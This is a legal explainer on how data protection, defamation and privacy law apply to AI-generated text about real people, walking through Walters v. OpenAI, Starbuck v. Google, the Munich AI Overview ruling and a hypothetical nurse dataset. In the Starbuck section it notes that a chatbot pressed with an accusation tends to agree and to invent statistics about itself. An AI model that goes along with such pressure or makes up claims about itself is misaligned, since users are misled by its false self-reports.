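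By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when users asked about people, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. But noyb said the false information might remain inside the model. An earlier complaint, from April 2024, concerned a public figure's date of birth, which OpenAI had said it could block in response to certain prompts but couldn't correct. The remedy noyb wants may therefore be hard to deliver. The EDPB accepts that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model, and it recommends output filters until better methods exist.

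Holmen's complaint was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after the case began, and noyb's case record shows no activity after 30 June 2025. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken over as lead authority, although noyb had argued that OpenAI's Irish office mostly handled sales and had no real say over the model. The date-of-birth complaint was also still pending in Austria in October 2026, according to noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that the move to Ireland may have absorbed or frozen other ChatGPT cases too. For now, someone in Holmen's position has a plausible legal argument but little prospect of a quick decision.

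### Safeguards

The research exceptions apply only if researchers protect the people in their data and use anonymous data where it would serve the purpose. Where it wouldn't, they should pseudonymise the data. The EDPB accepts directly identifying data only where the research strictly needs it. That will be rare for synthetic posts, since a realistic post about debt, for example, seldom needs a real debtor's name.

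Researchers should normally anonymise personal data before they publish results, although political scientists may name politicians and anyone may agree to be named. Other safeguards include ethics committees, secure systems that let approved users analyse data without downloading it, and contracts that forbid re-identification. The EDPB also lists synthetic data as a safeguard, which makes sense when it replaces real records inside a project, but the synthetic text needs the same checks as anything else before release.

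Oh and colleagues argue that AI research on social media effectively always requires a data protection impact assessment, because it tends to combine large amounts of data, several datasets and new technology. In the assessment, researchers describe what the project will do, explain why it needs the data and set out the risks and how to reduce them. Oh and colleagues recommend updating it throughout the project, which is especially sensible for synthetic text because nobody can know whether a model has written a confession until the posts exist. The EDPB would have researchers consider defamation, stigma and the effects on relatives, so an assessment that covers only data leaks would be too narrow.

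Oh and colleagues also say that social-media data cannot be truly anonymised. That is a safe assumption for a single rewritten post, but it is too strong for a large synthetic corpus like the one about debt.

### Requests to correct, erase or object

Someone who finds themselves in generated text can ask the controller to correct it, erase it or stop using their data. The controller normally has a month to respond. If the controller can't tell which records concern the person, the person may have to supply identifying details, even if they would prefer not to reveal their name.

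Correcting invented text often means erasing it, since there may be no true version of a post that the person never wrote. A controller can easily delete a row from a dataset, but must also take reasonable steps to tell others using the published data about the person's request. It is harder to remove a false claim from a chatbot. The accusations against Martin Bernklau, the German court reporter, returned to Copilot's answers within days of disappearing.

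Researchers may refuse to erase data if doing so would make their research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB expects this to be uncommon. Losing one person's data usually won't do that to a study of thousands, but researchers whose study depends on a handful of people may have better grounds to refuse. In the EDPB's example, a software developer who has changed his first name asks an institute to remove an old entry from a record of who wrote a program. The institute may refuse because it is studying that history and needs to know who took part at each point.

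Few researchers could make the same argument about a synthetic dataset. If the beekeeper who borrowed money to sue his brother asked for his post to be removed from 50,000 synthetic posts about debt, the dataset would be just as useful without it. The argument is stronger if other scientists need the exact file to check a published result, though the researcher could withdraw the public file and keep a restricted copy for them.

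The right to object applies where the controller relies on public interest or legitimate interest. People who object have to give reasons connected with their own situation, such as a rare disease that makes them recognisable. Researchers, including private ones whose interest coincides with the public's, can refuse an objection if the processing is strictly necessary for a task in the public interest. National laws can further limit this and other rights for research, including the right to correction, so the rules may differ between Denmark and Italy.

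### Journalism, scholarship and art

Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. They must exempt journalism and academic, artistic and literary expression from the duties above where this is necessary to protect that freedom. A newspaper couldn't investigate a corrupt mayor, for example, if it needed a special law to mention the alleged bribes and had to warn the mayor within a month. Article 85 doesn't create the exemptions itself, so publishers and researchers have to rely on national law.

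Those laws differ a great deal. A Swedish statute sets the GDPR aside wherever it would conflict with the country's constitutional protections for the press and broadcasting. Ireland exempts processing where compliance would be incompatible with its journalistic, academic, artistic or literary purpose, given the importance of free expression. Austria exempted media companies almost entirely until 2022, when its Constitutional Court struck down the rule because it left no room to weigh privacy against press freedom, and parliament had to write a new rule.

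The Court of Justice reads "journalism" broadly. In *Satamedia* (2008), it held that journalism covers activities whose purpose is to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, whoever carries them out. In *Buivids* (2019), it accepted that a man who filmed police officers and put the video on YouTube might qualify, but added that not everything published online is journalism. A generated news summary could therefore qualify, even if its publisher isn't a newspaper. The journalism exemption is harder to claim for an invented quotation presented as real, because misrepresenting someone's words isn't necessary for free expression.

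Invented posts in a dataset fall somewhere between research and expression. Giving a voice to someone from the news in a novel is literary expression, and quoting a few synthetic posts in a scholarly article is academic expression. A file of 10,000 rows for training a classifier looks more like research material, so its creator may well have to use the research provisions, with their safeguards, instead of the broader exemption for expression. Countries can draw this line differently, so a researcher who wants to rely on the exemption should get local legal advice.

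### Purely personal use

The GDPR doesn't apply to people who use data for purely personal or household activities. Someone who asks a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with their sister, using details of her illness, is probably exempt as long as the result stays private. The GDPR still applies to the company that provides the chatbot.

The exemption generally ends when someone makes the text public. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had put up web pages about her colleagues, one of whom had injured her foot and was working half-time. The Court of Justice held that the pages weren't a personal activity, because anyone on the internet could read them, and that the injury was health data. Authorities still act against individuals. EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines private individual for credit check* (2026) describes an October 2026 decision against someone who had run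 a credit check on another person and published personal data without a legal basis. Someone who publicly posted a joke confession in a real neighbour's voice could face similar action.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since changed parts of it. An act passed in 2025 defines scientific research as any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, commercial or not, which is a simpler test than the EDPB's six factors. The research exceptions still don't protect work likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. British law expressly treats data about alleged offences like data about convictions. Unlike Article 10, it lets controllers use such data if the person has manifestly made it public. Journalists, academics, artists and writers are exempt from most duties if they reasonably believe that publication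 is in the public interest and that compliance would be incompatible with their work. Britain also makes it a crime, with some defences, to re-identify people from de-identified data without the controller's consent.

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but usually not a researcher who read about a patient in the newspaper. About twenty states have broader privacy laws. California's applies mainly to larger for-profit businesses, and it excludes information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. Synthetic text is usually based on news stories and public posts, so these laws don't cover much of its source material. An American who objects to an invented confession will more often have to sue for defamation or under one of the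 privacy torts, civil claims that courts developed case by case.

### The nurse example

The university is the controller, and it may well have a legal basis for studying how people discuss hospital scandals, but the posts are much harder to justify. The one about painkillers contains health data that the nurse never made public, and the confessions describe a crime, so the university would need a national law that permits both uses. The researcher doesn't know the nurse's name but could probably reach the nurse through the newspaper, and a notice on a university website would be a poor substitute. The confessions would also be difficult to defend as accurate, because they have no basis in the article. If the nurse asked for the posts to be erased, the researcher could hardly say that the study depended on this particular nurse. An exemption for academic expression might help in some countries,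 but changing the details until nobody could recognise the nurse would remove the need for one.

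## When is generated text defamatory, and who is liable?

Under American defamation law, a claimant has to show that the defendant was at fault. This is hard to show against a company whose model invented an accusation, because nobody at the company chose the words. It is easier to show against someone who published the accusation without checking it.

### What a claimant has to prove

The elements of defamation are broadly the same across US states, though the details differ. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a guide from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, covers most of them for generated text.

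| Element | What the claimant must show | What can be different when a model wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| False statement of fact | The text asserts something untrue | Both sides often agree that it is false, but the company may argue that no sensible reader would take it as fact |
| About the claimant | Readers would understand whom it describes | The model may have merged two people |
| Communicated | At least one other person received it | Each user may get a different answer, and nobody may keep a copy |
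| Fault | The defendant was careless, or worse | No person wrote or approved the sentence |
| Harm | The statement damaged the claimant | The claimant may never learn who read it |

"He is a dreadful nurse" is an opinion, while "he stole morphine" is a statement of fact. The text doesn't have to name the claimant if people who know them would realise who it is about. It doesn't need a large audience either. If the company behind a chatbot counts as the speaker, an answer to a single user may be enough.

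Many states presume harm when a statement accuses someone of a crime, which lawyers call defamation per se. Others, including Tennessee, require evidence of harm. Even in states that presume harm, a claimant may have to prove a high degree of fault to recover presumed damages if the statement concerns a matter of public interest.

### Negligence and actual malice

A private person generally has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to prove actual malice, which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the publisher acted out of spite. The evidence must also be clear and convincing, which is more than civil claimants usually need. The Supreme Court set the actual malice standard for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964)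 to keep honest mistakes from ruining their critics, and later extended it to other public figures. Someone who has joined a single public debate can be a public figure for that subject only.

These rules assume a human author. When a newspaper prints a false accusation, the claimant's lawyers can question the reporter and read the editor's emails to find out what they knew. It makes little sense to ask what a language model knew, and its developers didn't see the sentence before the user did. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Meghan Adams (2026) explains that a claimant who sues an organisation has to prove actual malice in the particular people responsible for the publication. Hundreds of employees may have shaped a model without any of them approving what it wrote about a particular person.

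Techdirt's *OpenAI Sued For Defamation Over ChatGPT ‘Hallucination’* (2023) argued that a developer probably doesn't act with actual malice just because it knows its model sometimes invents things. The company would have to know that the model had made up the accusation in question.

Negligence is a more promising argument because it depends on what the company did rather than what anyone there believed. A claimant could argue that the company released a model without enough testing, or left out a filter that its competitors use. To prove this, the claimant needs evidence of what careful developers do, usually from a hired expert.

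### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters is an American radio host who calls himself the "loudest voice in America fighting for gun rights". In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes the exchange. ChatGPT accurately summarised the parts of the complaint that Riehl pasted in, but when he gave it a link to the document, it replied that it had no internet access. After he kept trying, it told him that the suit accused Walters, as the foundation's treasurer, of embezzling money. Walters wasn't a party to the suit, and it didn't accuse him of anything.

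Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. In May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three grounds, each enough to decide the case.

Cason's first ground was that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a date before the lawsuit, and OpenAI's terms warned of errors. Riehl also had a copy of the complaint, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses" (the order, quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Cason also found that Riehl had not in fact believed the answer, and that within about 90 minutes he had established it was false.

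Second, Cason held that Walters had not shown fault of either kind. He offered no evidence of how a reasonable AI company would behave or how OpenAI had fallen short, while OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. According to the ABA Journal, Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people at random. Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. In her view, the lawyer's argument would have made OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been.

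She also held that Walters was a public figure, at least on gun rights, as OpenAI had argued. The statement of facts in OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) begins with the heading "Walters Is a Nationally Known Public Figure". As a public figure, Walters had to prove actual malice, which he couldn't do because he couldn't show even negligence.

The third ground was damages. Walters had testified that the answer did him no harm and that he wasn't asking for compensation. Georgia law might have presumed harm because the answer accused him of a crime, but his testimony rebutted the presumption. He couldn't get punitive damages because he hadn't proved actual malice and had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia requires first.

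Cason was probably right about the damages, and that ground alone would have ended the case. Her other two grounds may not help AI companies much in later cases, because most people who ask a chatbot about a neighbour don't have the court papers to check the answer against and haven't learned from experience to distrust it. Quinn Emanuel doubts that courts will generally let disclaimers defeat these claims, given that companies market the same tools as accurate research assistants.

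Her comparison with a fallible publisher is also generous to OpenAI. A careful newspaper knows it will make some mistakes, but it still checks an accusation of embezzlement before printing it, whereas OpenAI checked no individual answer. A better-prepared claimant might argue that a reasonable company would prevent its model from naming anyone as a criminal without citing a source, and could call an expert to testify that this was feasible. The law firm Haynes Boone points out that *Walters* is one trial court's view of unusual facts.

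### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 statements that he says Google's AI tools made about him between 14 August and 17 October that year, including that he had shot a man in the leg and that several women had accused him of sexual assault. He says the tools invented all of these claims and the sources they cited. Google doesn't contend that any of the statements are true.

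On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. She made no finding about what happened, because at this stage a Delaware judge accepts the claimant's factual allegations and asks whether success is possible, even if improbable. She also didn't have to decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed, for this motion only, that it can.

Google's first main argument was that Starbuck hadn't shown that anyone else received the statements. He had alleged that his children, his colleagues and two people who approached him in 2025 had received them. One of the two asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other believed he had taken part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He also alleged that Google's AI had generated text saying it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users.

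Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe an AI that he otherwise described as a habitual liar. Adams replied that it was possible that the system tracked its users and had given a true answer this time. That was a fair reading of a very lenient rule, but the figure will probably not be accepted at the next stage. Chatbots readily invent statistics about themselves, and they don't normally have access to records of what other users were told. Starbuck will need Google's logs or testimony from actual readers. His lawyer accepted at the hearing that the two people would probably have to give evidence, and that naming them might be a problem.

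Google relied on *Walters* to argue that its disclaimers would have stopped a reasonable person from believing the output. Adams noted that Cason had ruled after seeing evidence of which warnings Riehl received, while she had no evidence of what users asking about Starbuck had seen. She also pointed out that a claimant in Delaware only has to prove that a reader would understand the statement as defamatory, not that a reader believed it. This removes one of the difficulties Walters faced.

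The parties agreed, for this motion, that Starbuck is a public figure, so the other main dispute was over actual malice. He alleged that he had complained publicly to Google about its earlier chatbot, Bard, in December 2023 and February 2024. A Google employee corresponded with him, then wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He also sent two letters that reached Google's legal department, on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before all 22 statements. Adams hadn't seen the letters, but she held that they might have identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have acted.

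Adams also let Starbuck rely on the AI's alleged admission that Google had given it a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics the company's executives dislike, though she called the theory sensational. The admission is poor evidence because a model's output is not a reliable account of why its developers built it as they did, and pressing a model with an accusation often produces agreement. The letters are much better evidence, provided their contents support Starbuck's case.

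Google's remaining argument was about harm. Starbuck lives in Tennessee, where courts don't presume harm, but Adams held that Starbuck's fear of a violent attack on himself or his family was enough for now under either state's law.

Starbuck isn't seeking damages for the Bard statements, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as being about Bard. In the opinion, those statements are background and matter only because they may show that Google had warning.

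### Keene, Wolf River and Battle

James Keene is an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women and cited a Wikipedia article that did not contain this claim. The series shows Keene befriending a suspected serial killer in prison, so the summary may have conflated the two men.

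In January 2026, Google argued in Keene's defamation suit that ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as fact because of the accompanying disclaimers, according to Mealey's' *Google* (2026). Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Illinois, let part of the case go ahead in September. He found that the two sides disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared at all, Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports. Keene counts as a limited public figure, so he will have to prove actual malice.

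In his amended complaint of 14 October, Keene alleges that he complained to Google in May 2025 and that Google privately apologised for an unknown error. He also alleges that an Overview of 15 June 2026 again described him as serving life, and that others in the following months called him a gun dealer and a "drug-dealing kingpin". Google had not answered these allegations by mid-October. If Keene can prove them, the June 2026 statement will be his best evidence, because Google would have known about that error for a year. His 2025 complaints are weaker evidence that Google knew the later claims about guns and drugs were false.

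Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger case on harm. It sued Google in March 2025 over a false claim in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result. It claims between $110 million and $210 million in damages, although the cancellations it has documented total hundreds of thousands of dollars. Google moved the case to federal court, which sent it back to Minnesota state court in January 2026. In February the case was still at the pre-trial stage, with no ruling on whether Google is liable.

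Wolf River's allegations are close to the opposite of the facts in *Walters*. It alleges that the readers were members of the public with no special knowledge, that the summary displayed links that made it look reliable, and that some readers acted on it. Wolf River will have to prove only negligence if the court treats it as a private figure.

Some claims never reach a public ruling. Microsoft's Bing combined descriptions of Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, and Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. After describing the educator's career, it continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison". The educator sued for $25 million in 2023. In October 2024 the court sent the dispute to private arbitration, so the outcome may stay confidential.

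### What changes after a complaint

Courts usually judge fault at the moment of publication. A complaint that arrives after a newspaper has printed an article doesn't show what the editor knew when the article went to press. A chatbot is different because it writes a new answer each time someone asks. If the company that runs it receives a complaint about an accusation on Monday and the chatbot repeats the accusation on Tuesday, the company had notice before Tuesday's publication.

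This is why Starbuck and Keene both rely heavily on their complaints. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, suggests that Google's failure to act after its executives and lawyers knew about the false statements might amount to actual malice. The relevant knowledge would be the company's, so the question of what a model can know would not arise. If the plaintiff is a private person, a specific letter that the company ignored would also be good evidence of negligence.

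A complaint about one falsehood is weaker evidence that the company knew a later, different statement was false. Suppose someone tells a company that its chatbot has wrongly accused them of fraud, and a week later the chatbot wrongly accuses them of assault. The company knew that its model was unreliable about this person, but it didn't know that the assault was invented. A court might still find the company reckless for doing nothing after a long run of serious falsehoods about the same person. The company could, for instance, stop the model from making criminal allegations about that person unless it quotes a source.

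If complaints are too powerful, a corrupt politician could write to every AI company to deny a true story, and a company that feared lawsuits might remove it without checking. It seems reasonable to expect the complainant to identify the statement and give some reason to think it false, and the company to investigate within days. Someone who finds a false answer should save a dated screenshot along with the prompt, because the next user may see something different.

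A complaint can also lead to a settlement. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot generated text stating that he had taken part in the Capitol riot, and he alleged that Meta hadn't fixed the problem when he reported it. They settled that August, and Meta reportedly hired him to advise it on political bias. The terms are not public, so the settlement doesn't show what a court would have decided.

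### Section 230

In the United States, an AI company may have another defence that doesn't depend on fault. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites and their users from liability for content "provided by another information content provider". If a stranger writes on Facebook that a teacher is a thief, the teacher can sue the stranger but generally not Facebook. The law counts anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing content as its provider.

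An AI company can argue that its model only recombines what other people have written, in response to a prompt that a user wrote. Search engines have long shown extracts from web pages without being liable for them, and a summary that closely follows a single article is similar. Also, if companies were liable for every false sentence, they might stop their models from discussing living people at all, including people whose conduct the public needs to know about.

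One reply is that an invented accusation has no other provider. No website had published the claim that Walters embezzled money, so if OpenAI didn't provide it, nobody did. Law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer take this side, arguing in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 offers no protection for AI-generated content.

The argument for liability is stronger than the argument against it when the model invented the claim. Liability is less clear when a summary accurately repeats a false newspaper story, because the accusation comes from the newspaper and the model supplies only the wording. The answer may depend on how much that wording adds. If the article says that police questioned a man and the summary says that they caught him, the model added the damaging part.

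*Bouck*, a case about advertising on social media, gives claimants some support. The court let claims continue on the theory that a platform's generative tools can make it a creator of unlawful content. But the judge was only assuming the allegations to be true, and other courts don't have to follow the ruling, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) explains. The defamation cases haven't settled the matter. Cason decided *Walters* on other grounds, and Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's claim did not include Section 230.

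### The Munich ruling

A German court has been much more willing to treat generated text as the company's own. In a decision reported in June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishing companies, Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. When users searched for either name with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, the AI Overview answered yes and described the company as known for dubious business practices. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* adds that the Overview also listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps. The Overview had confused the publishers with other companies.

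Google relied on earlier German rulings that treat search engines as only indirectly responsible for what they display, because they help people find other people's content. The court held that those rulings didn't apply. None of the linked pages made the claims about the publishers. The Overview had combined material from several sites into new statements, and only Google controlled the system that did so. The court therefore treated the statements as Google's own and held Google directly responsible for them.

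Google also argued that users know AI answers can be unreliable and can check the links. The court replied that the Overview read as a complete answer and gave no hint that it might be wrong. According to So, the court remarked that Google was undermining its own product by describing it as largely untrustworthy. The court also worried that if Google weren't responsible, the publishers would have nobody to sue, since no other website had made the accusation. Much the same point is an argument against applying Section 230 to invented claims.

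Google's claim that users find the summaries useful but don't believe them is hard to accept. A disclaimer can reasonably warn people to check important facts, but it shouldn't excuse a confident "yes" when someone asks whether a named company is a scam.

The ruling departs less from American law than it may seem to, because the publishers sought a different remedy, an order to stop the false statements. German courts can grant such an order without proof of fault, so the court didn't have to consider what anyone at Google knew. Walters, Starbuck and Keene all sued for defamation under rules that require fault. A German claimant seeking compensation would generally have to prove fault too.

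The claimants were also companies, so the ruling concerned business reputation. A private person whom an Overview falsely called a criminal would probably have at least as strong a claim, because German law protects individuals' dignity and private life as well as their reputation. Martin Bernklau's complaint about Copilot failed under criminal law, but under the Munich court's approach he could have sued the company behind it in the civil courts.

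The order is temporary, and a higher court may overturn it. Google said in June that it would appeal, and that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" rather than how Overviews work in general.

### Other countries

A Hamburg court reached a similar decision before the Munich one. In September 2025 it issued a preliminary order against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had falsely claimed that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact. As in the Munich case, the claimant was an organisation.

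Courts in Canada and Australia have said less about generated text. Ashley MacIsaac's claim against Google may lead to one of the first Canadian rulings on a generated summary. In Australia, the mayor Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery. He had actually helped to expose the bribery, and he later dropped the matter. Australia's High Court held in *Google v Defteros* (2022) that Google had not published a newspaper article merely by linking to it in search results. A court could easily distinguish that case from one about a generated summary, because Google does not write any of the article it links to.

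In India, the news agency ANI has sued OpenAI in Delhi over fabricated content that ChatGPT attributed to it, including an interview with a politician that never took place. The case also involves copyright, and OpenAI disputes that the Delhi court has jurisdiction. It was still pending in February 2026.

Some countries don't require claimants to prove fault. In England and Wales, the defendant generally has to prove that the statement was true or rely on another defence, though the claimant must show that it caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation. Someone who releases a dataset worldwide may have to consider the rules of any country where the people it depicts live and are known.

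### The person who prompts and publishes

Most of these cases are against AI companies, but a person who repeats a false statement can also be liable. Haynes Boone gives the example of a reporter who asks a chatbot about a college football player. The chatbot generates a statement that the player was arrested for drunk driving, which is true only of another player with the same name, and the reporter prints it without checking. The player could sue the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company.

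His strongest claim would probably be against the newspaper. A reporter who prints an arrest without calling the police or looking for a court record has skipped a check that every journalism student learns, so negligence would be easy to explain to a jury. AEI (2025), an American think tank, argues that this division of liability is good policy. Under *Walters*, AI companies have a reason to warn users and reduce errors, while publishers have a reason to check.

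AEI's division works when there is a publisher. The organisers who cancelled MacIsaac's concert got their information directly from Google, with no newspaper in between. If the AI company is hardly ever liable, people in his position have no one to sue. The argument for AEI's division is therefore stronger for a chatbot that a journalist uses for research than for a summary that appears unrequested above the search results for someone's name.

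The prompt can change who is responsible. If someone asks a neutral question and the answer includes an invented crime, the model made up the accusation. If someone tells the model to write a confession by a real person, the user chose the subject and the accusation, and the model filled in the sentences. The AI company would also have a good defence to a claim over sending the text to that user, who knew it was fictional. The person's reputation is at risk once the user passes the text on to people who don't know it is fictional.

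A user's chat history can become evidence in a defamation case. Lawyers ordinarily have to reconstruct what a writer knew, but with generated text, as Quinn Emanuel notes, there may be a record of the prompt, the answer and what the user did next. If the user asked the model for a source, got none and published anyway, the record would support a finding of recklessness. It can also help a careful user by showing that they checked a claim and corrected it.

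Scott Shambaugh would have had trouble suing Ars Technica for defamation over the quotations it failed to check, because they didn't make him look bad. A careless publisher isn't liable for defamation if the false statement doesn't damage the person's reputation.

Researchers also publish when they release a dataset, although they may not think of it that way. American courts generally presume that somebody has read an article in a circulating newspaper, but they might not presume the same for one row in a large dataset. The claimant might then have to find a person who read the row, since a program that processes it isn't a reader. One reader is enough, and the claimant may already know of one if a colleague sent them the text.

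The researcher's university may also be liable, since employers are generally legally responsible for what their staff do as part of their jobs. The website that hosts the file has much better protection. In the United States, Section 230 should cover the host because the researcher supplied the text, even if it doesn't cover the AI company.

The researcher can't easily rely on Section 230, which protects users of online services who pass on what somebody else provided. They might argue that the AI company provided the posts, but a person who chose the article, wrote the prompt and selected the output at least helped create them. Someone who later downloads the dataset and reposts a row unchanged has a stronger claim to protection, though it is less certain if they remove the documentation that explains where the row came from.

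A researcher who uses a model to summarise real news stories is in much the same position as a reporter. Checking every sentence in 50,000 summaries by hand isn't practical, and a court might not expect it. Searching the summaries for accusations of crime before release, and comparing any matches with their sources, would be good evidence of reasonable care.

### The nurse example

Colleagues would know who the posts are about, and only one of them needs to read the posts for them to count as published. In the posts, the nurse confesses to theft, which the article doesn't allege, and many states would treat that as defamatory without proof of harm. The nurse is probably a private person and would have to prove only negligence. That shouldn't be difficult if the posts read as fact, because the researcher had the article and could see that it reported no finding of theft. A claim against the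 AI company would be weak, since it sent the posts only to someone who had asked for them and knew they were invented, so the researcher and the university are the more likely defendants. Their best defence would be that the posts were clearly fiction, or that the nurse did take the medicines.

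## What if the text is true, fictional or labelled as AI-generated?

True text can't be defamatory under American law, but it can still invade someone's privacy. Calling a text fiction offers little protection if readers recognise a real person in it and believe what they read. The EU now makes publishers label some AI-generated text, though a label doesn't make the text lawful and probably prevents only part of the harm.

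### True but private

In most US states, people can sue over the publication of true facts about their private lives, a claim called public disclosure of private facts. The usual version comes from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. The defendant must have publicised something about the claimant's private life in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The claim fails if the public has a legitimate interest in the matter.

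Publicising a fact means telling the public at large, or enough people that it is bound to become widely known. A single colleague who opens a dataset and recognises someone would not meet this test, although one reader can be enough for defamation. A file that anyone can download might meet it, but a court could reasonably doubt that if only thirty people had downloaded it.

Most of these claims fail because the facts are newsworthy. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a newspaper had printed the full name of a woman who reported a rape. A trainee had copied the name from a police report left in a press room. The Supreme Court overturned the woman's damages award, holding that a state may punish the publication of true, lawfully obtained information on a matter of public significance only to protect an interest of the highest order. The Court didn't abolish the claim, but it made it hard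 to win against the press.

*Haynes v. Alfred A. Knopf* (1993) concerned a book closer to what a researcher might write. Nicholas Lemann's history of Black migration from the American South to Chicago described how a man called Luther Haynes drank heavily and left his first wife. Haynes had since remarried, found steady work and become a church deacon. Judge Richard Posner ruled for the publisher because the details helped to explain a subject of public concern. He also concluded that changing the names wouldn't have helped, since anyone who knew the family would have recognised them. To disguise them, Lemann would have had to change the facts, and the book would no longer have been history.

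A dataset of rewritten posts seldom needs true facts the way Lemann's book did, so a researcher would find it harder to argue that the intimate details were newsworthy. But American courts generally don't treat facts as private once the person has left them open to public view, so a rewrite that only repeats a public post is hard to challenge. The risk is higher when a model links a pseudonymous account about addiction to a named teacher, since the link was never public. Even then, the teacher couldn't sue for disclosure of private facts in New York or North Carolina, whose courts don't recognise that claim.

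European courts give privacy more weight. They balance it against freedom of expression, and the European Convention on Human Rights protects both. In *Von Hannover v. Germany* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany should have protected Princess Caroline of Monaco from magazine photographs of her daily life. The court's decisive reason was that the pictures served public curiosity about her but contributed nothing to a debate of general interest.

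Two British cases show that publishing true statements can still violate privacy. The Daily Mirror correctly reported that the model Naomi Campbell, who had publicly denied taking drugs, was attending Narcotics Anonymous. Campbell accepted that the paper could correct her denial, but in 2004 the House of Lords ruled, by three to two, that it should not have published the details of her treatment. In *Bloomberg v. ZXC* (2022), the Supreme Court held that people under criminal investigation can generally expect privacy about the investigation until they are charged.

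English law also has an advantage for people when a model has guessed something about them. The Court of Appeal held in *McKennitt v. Ash* (2006) that a privacy claim depends on whether the information is private, not on whether it is true. If a model writes that a named teacher has depression, the teacher could therefore sue in England without saying whether the statement is true. In the United States, the teacher would need one kind of claim if it is true and another if it is false, and would eventually have to establish in open court which it is.

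### Fiction and changed names

Paul Bindrim, a California psychologist, ran group therapy sessions in the nude. The novelist Gwen Davis Mitchell joined one after promising in writing not to disclose what happened, then published *Touching*, a novel about a nude therapy group. Its therapist, Simon Herford, is a fat psychiatrist with long white hair, whereas Bindrim was clean-shaven and had short hair. Herford also bullies his patients and uses crude language that, according to recordings of the real session, Bindrim had not used.

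In *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979), a California appeals court upheld a defamation verdict for Bindrim over a character in Mitchell's novel. The test was whether a reasonable reader would understand the character to be Bindrim, acting as the book described. Several people who knew his work had recognised him despite the character's different name and appearance. Mitchell couldn't claim an honest mistake, because she had seen what really happened.

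The dissenting judge objected that Bindrim's argument treated Herford's similarities to him as identification and the differences as libel. On that reasoning, any novelist who starts from a real person and invents something unpleasant is at risk. The objection is persuasive for novels, whose readers expect invention, but less so for synthetic posts. A realistic post that keeps someone's circumstances and adds a crime gives readers little reason to separate the real part from the invented part.

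A resemblance between a character and a real person is not always enough to support a claim. A New York court dismissed a claim by Lisa Springer, whose former boyfriend had written a novel featuring a prostitute called Lisa with a similar build and some similar habits. The court thought nobody who knew Springer could believe she lived like the character. This ruling is hard to reconcile completely with the one in Bindrim's case, but the character there shared Bindrim's unusual job and his unusual way of doing it, which is much stronger evidence of identity than a shared first name.

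Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a more precise approach in its *Esra* decision of June 2007. Maxim Biller's novel *Esra* describes a writer's relationship with a woman whose life closely matches that of Biller's former girlfriend. The former girlfriend and her mother, who also recognised herself in the book, won a ban on it in the lower courts. The Constitutional Court held that readers should initially presume a novel to be fiction, even if they can recognise the people behind it. For a person to count as identifiable in law, the book must normally contain so many matching details that a reader who knows the circumstances can hardly avoid making the connection.

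The Court then applied a sliding scale. A closer match between a character and the real person makes the intrusion more serious, and an author has to change more when a book deals more with intimate matters. The Court upheld the former girlfriend's ban because she was recognisable and the book described her having sex and her daughter having a life-threatening illness. It found that the lower courts' reasoning did not justify the mother's ban, because they had not shown that readers would take the invented parts of her harsh portrayal as fact. Dissenting judges objected that nobody can judge a work of art by measuring how much of it matches reality.

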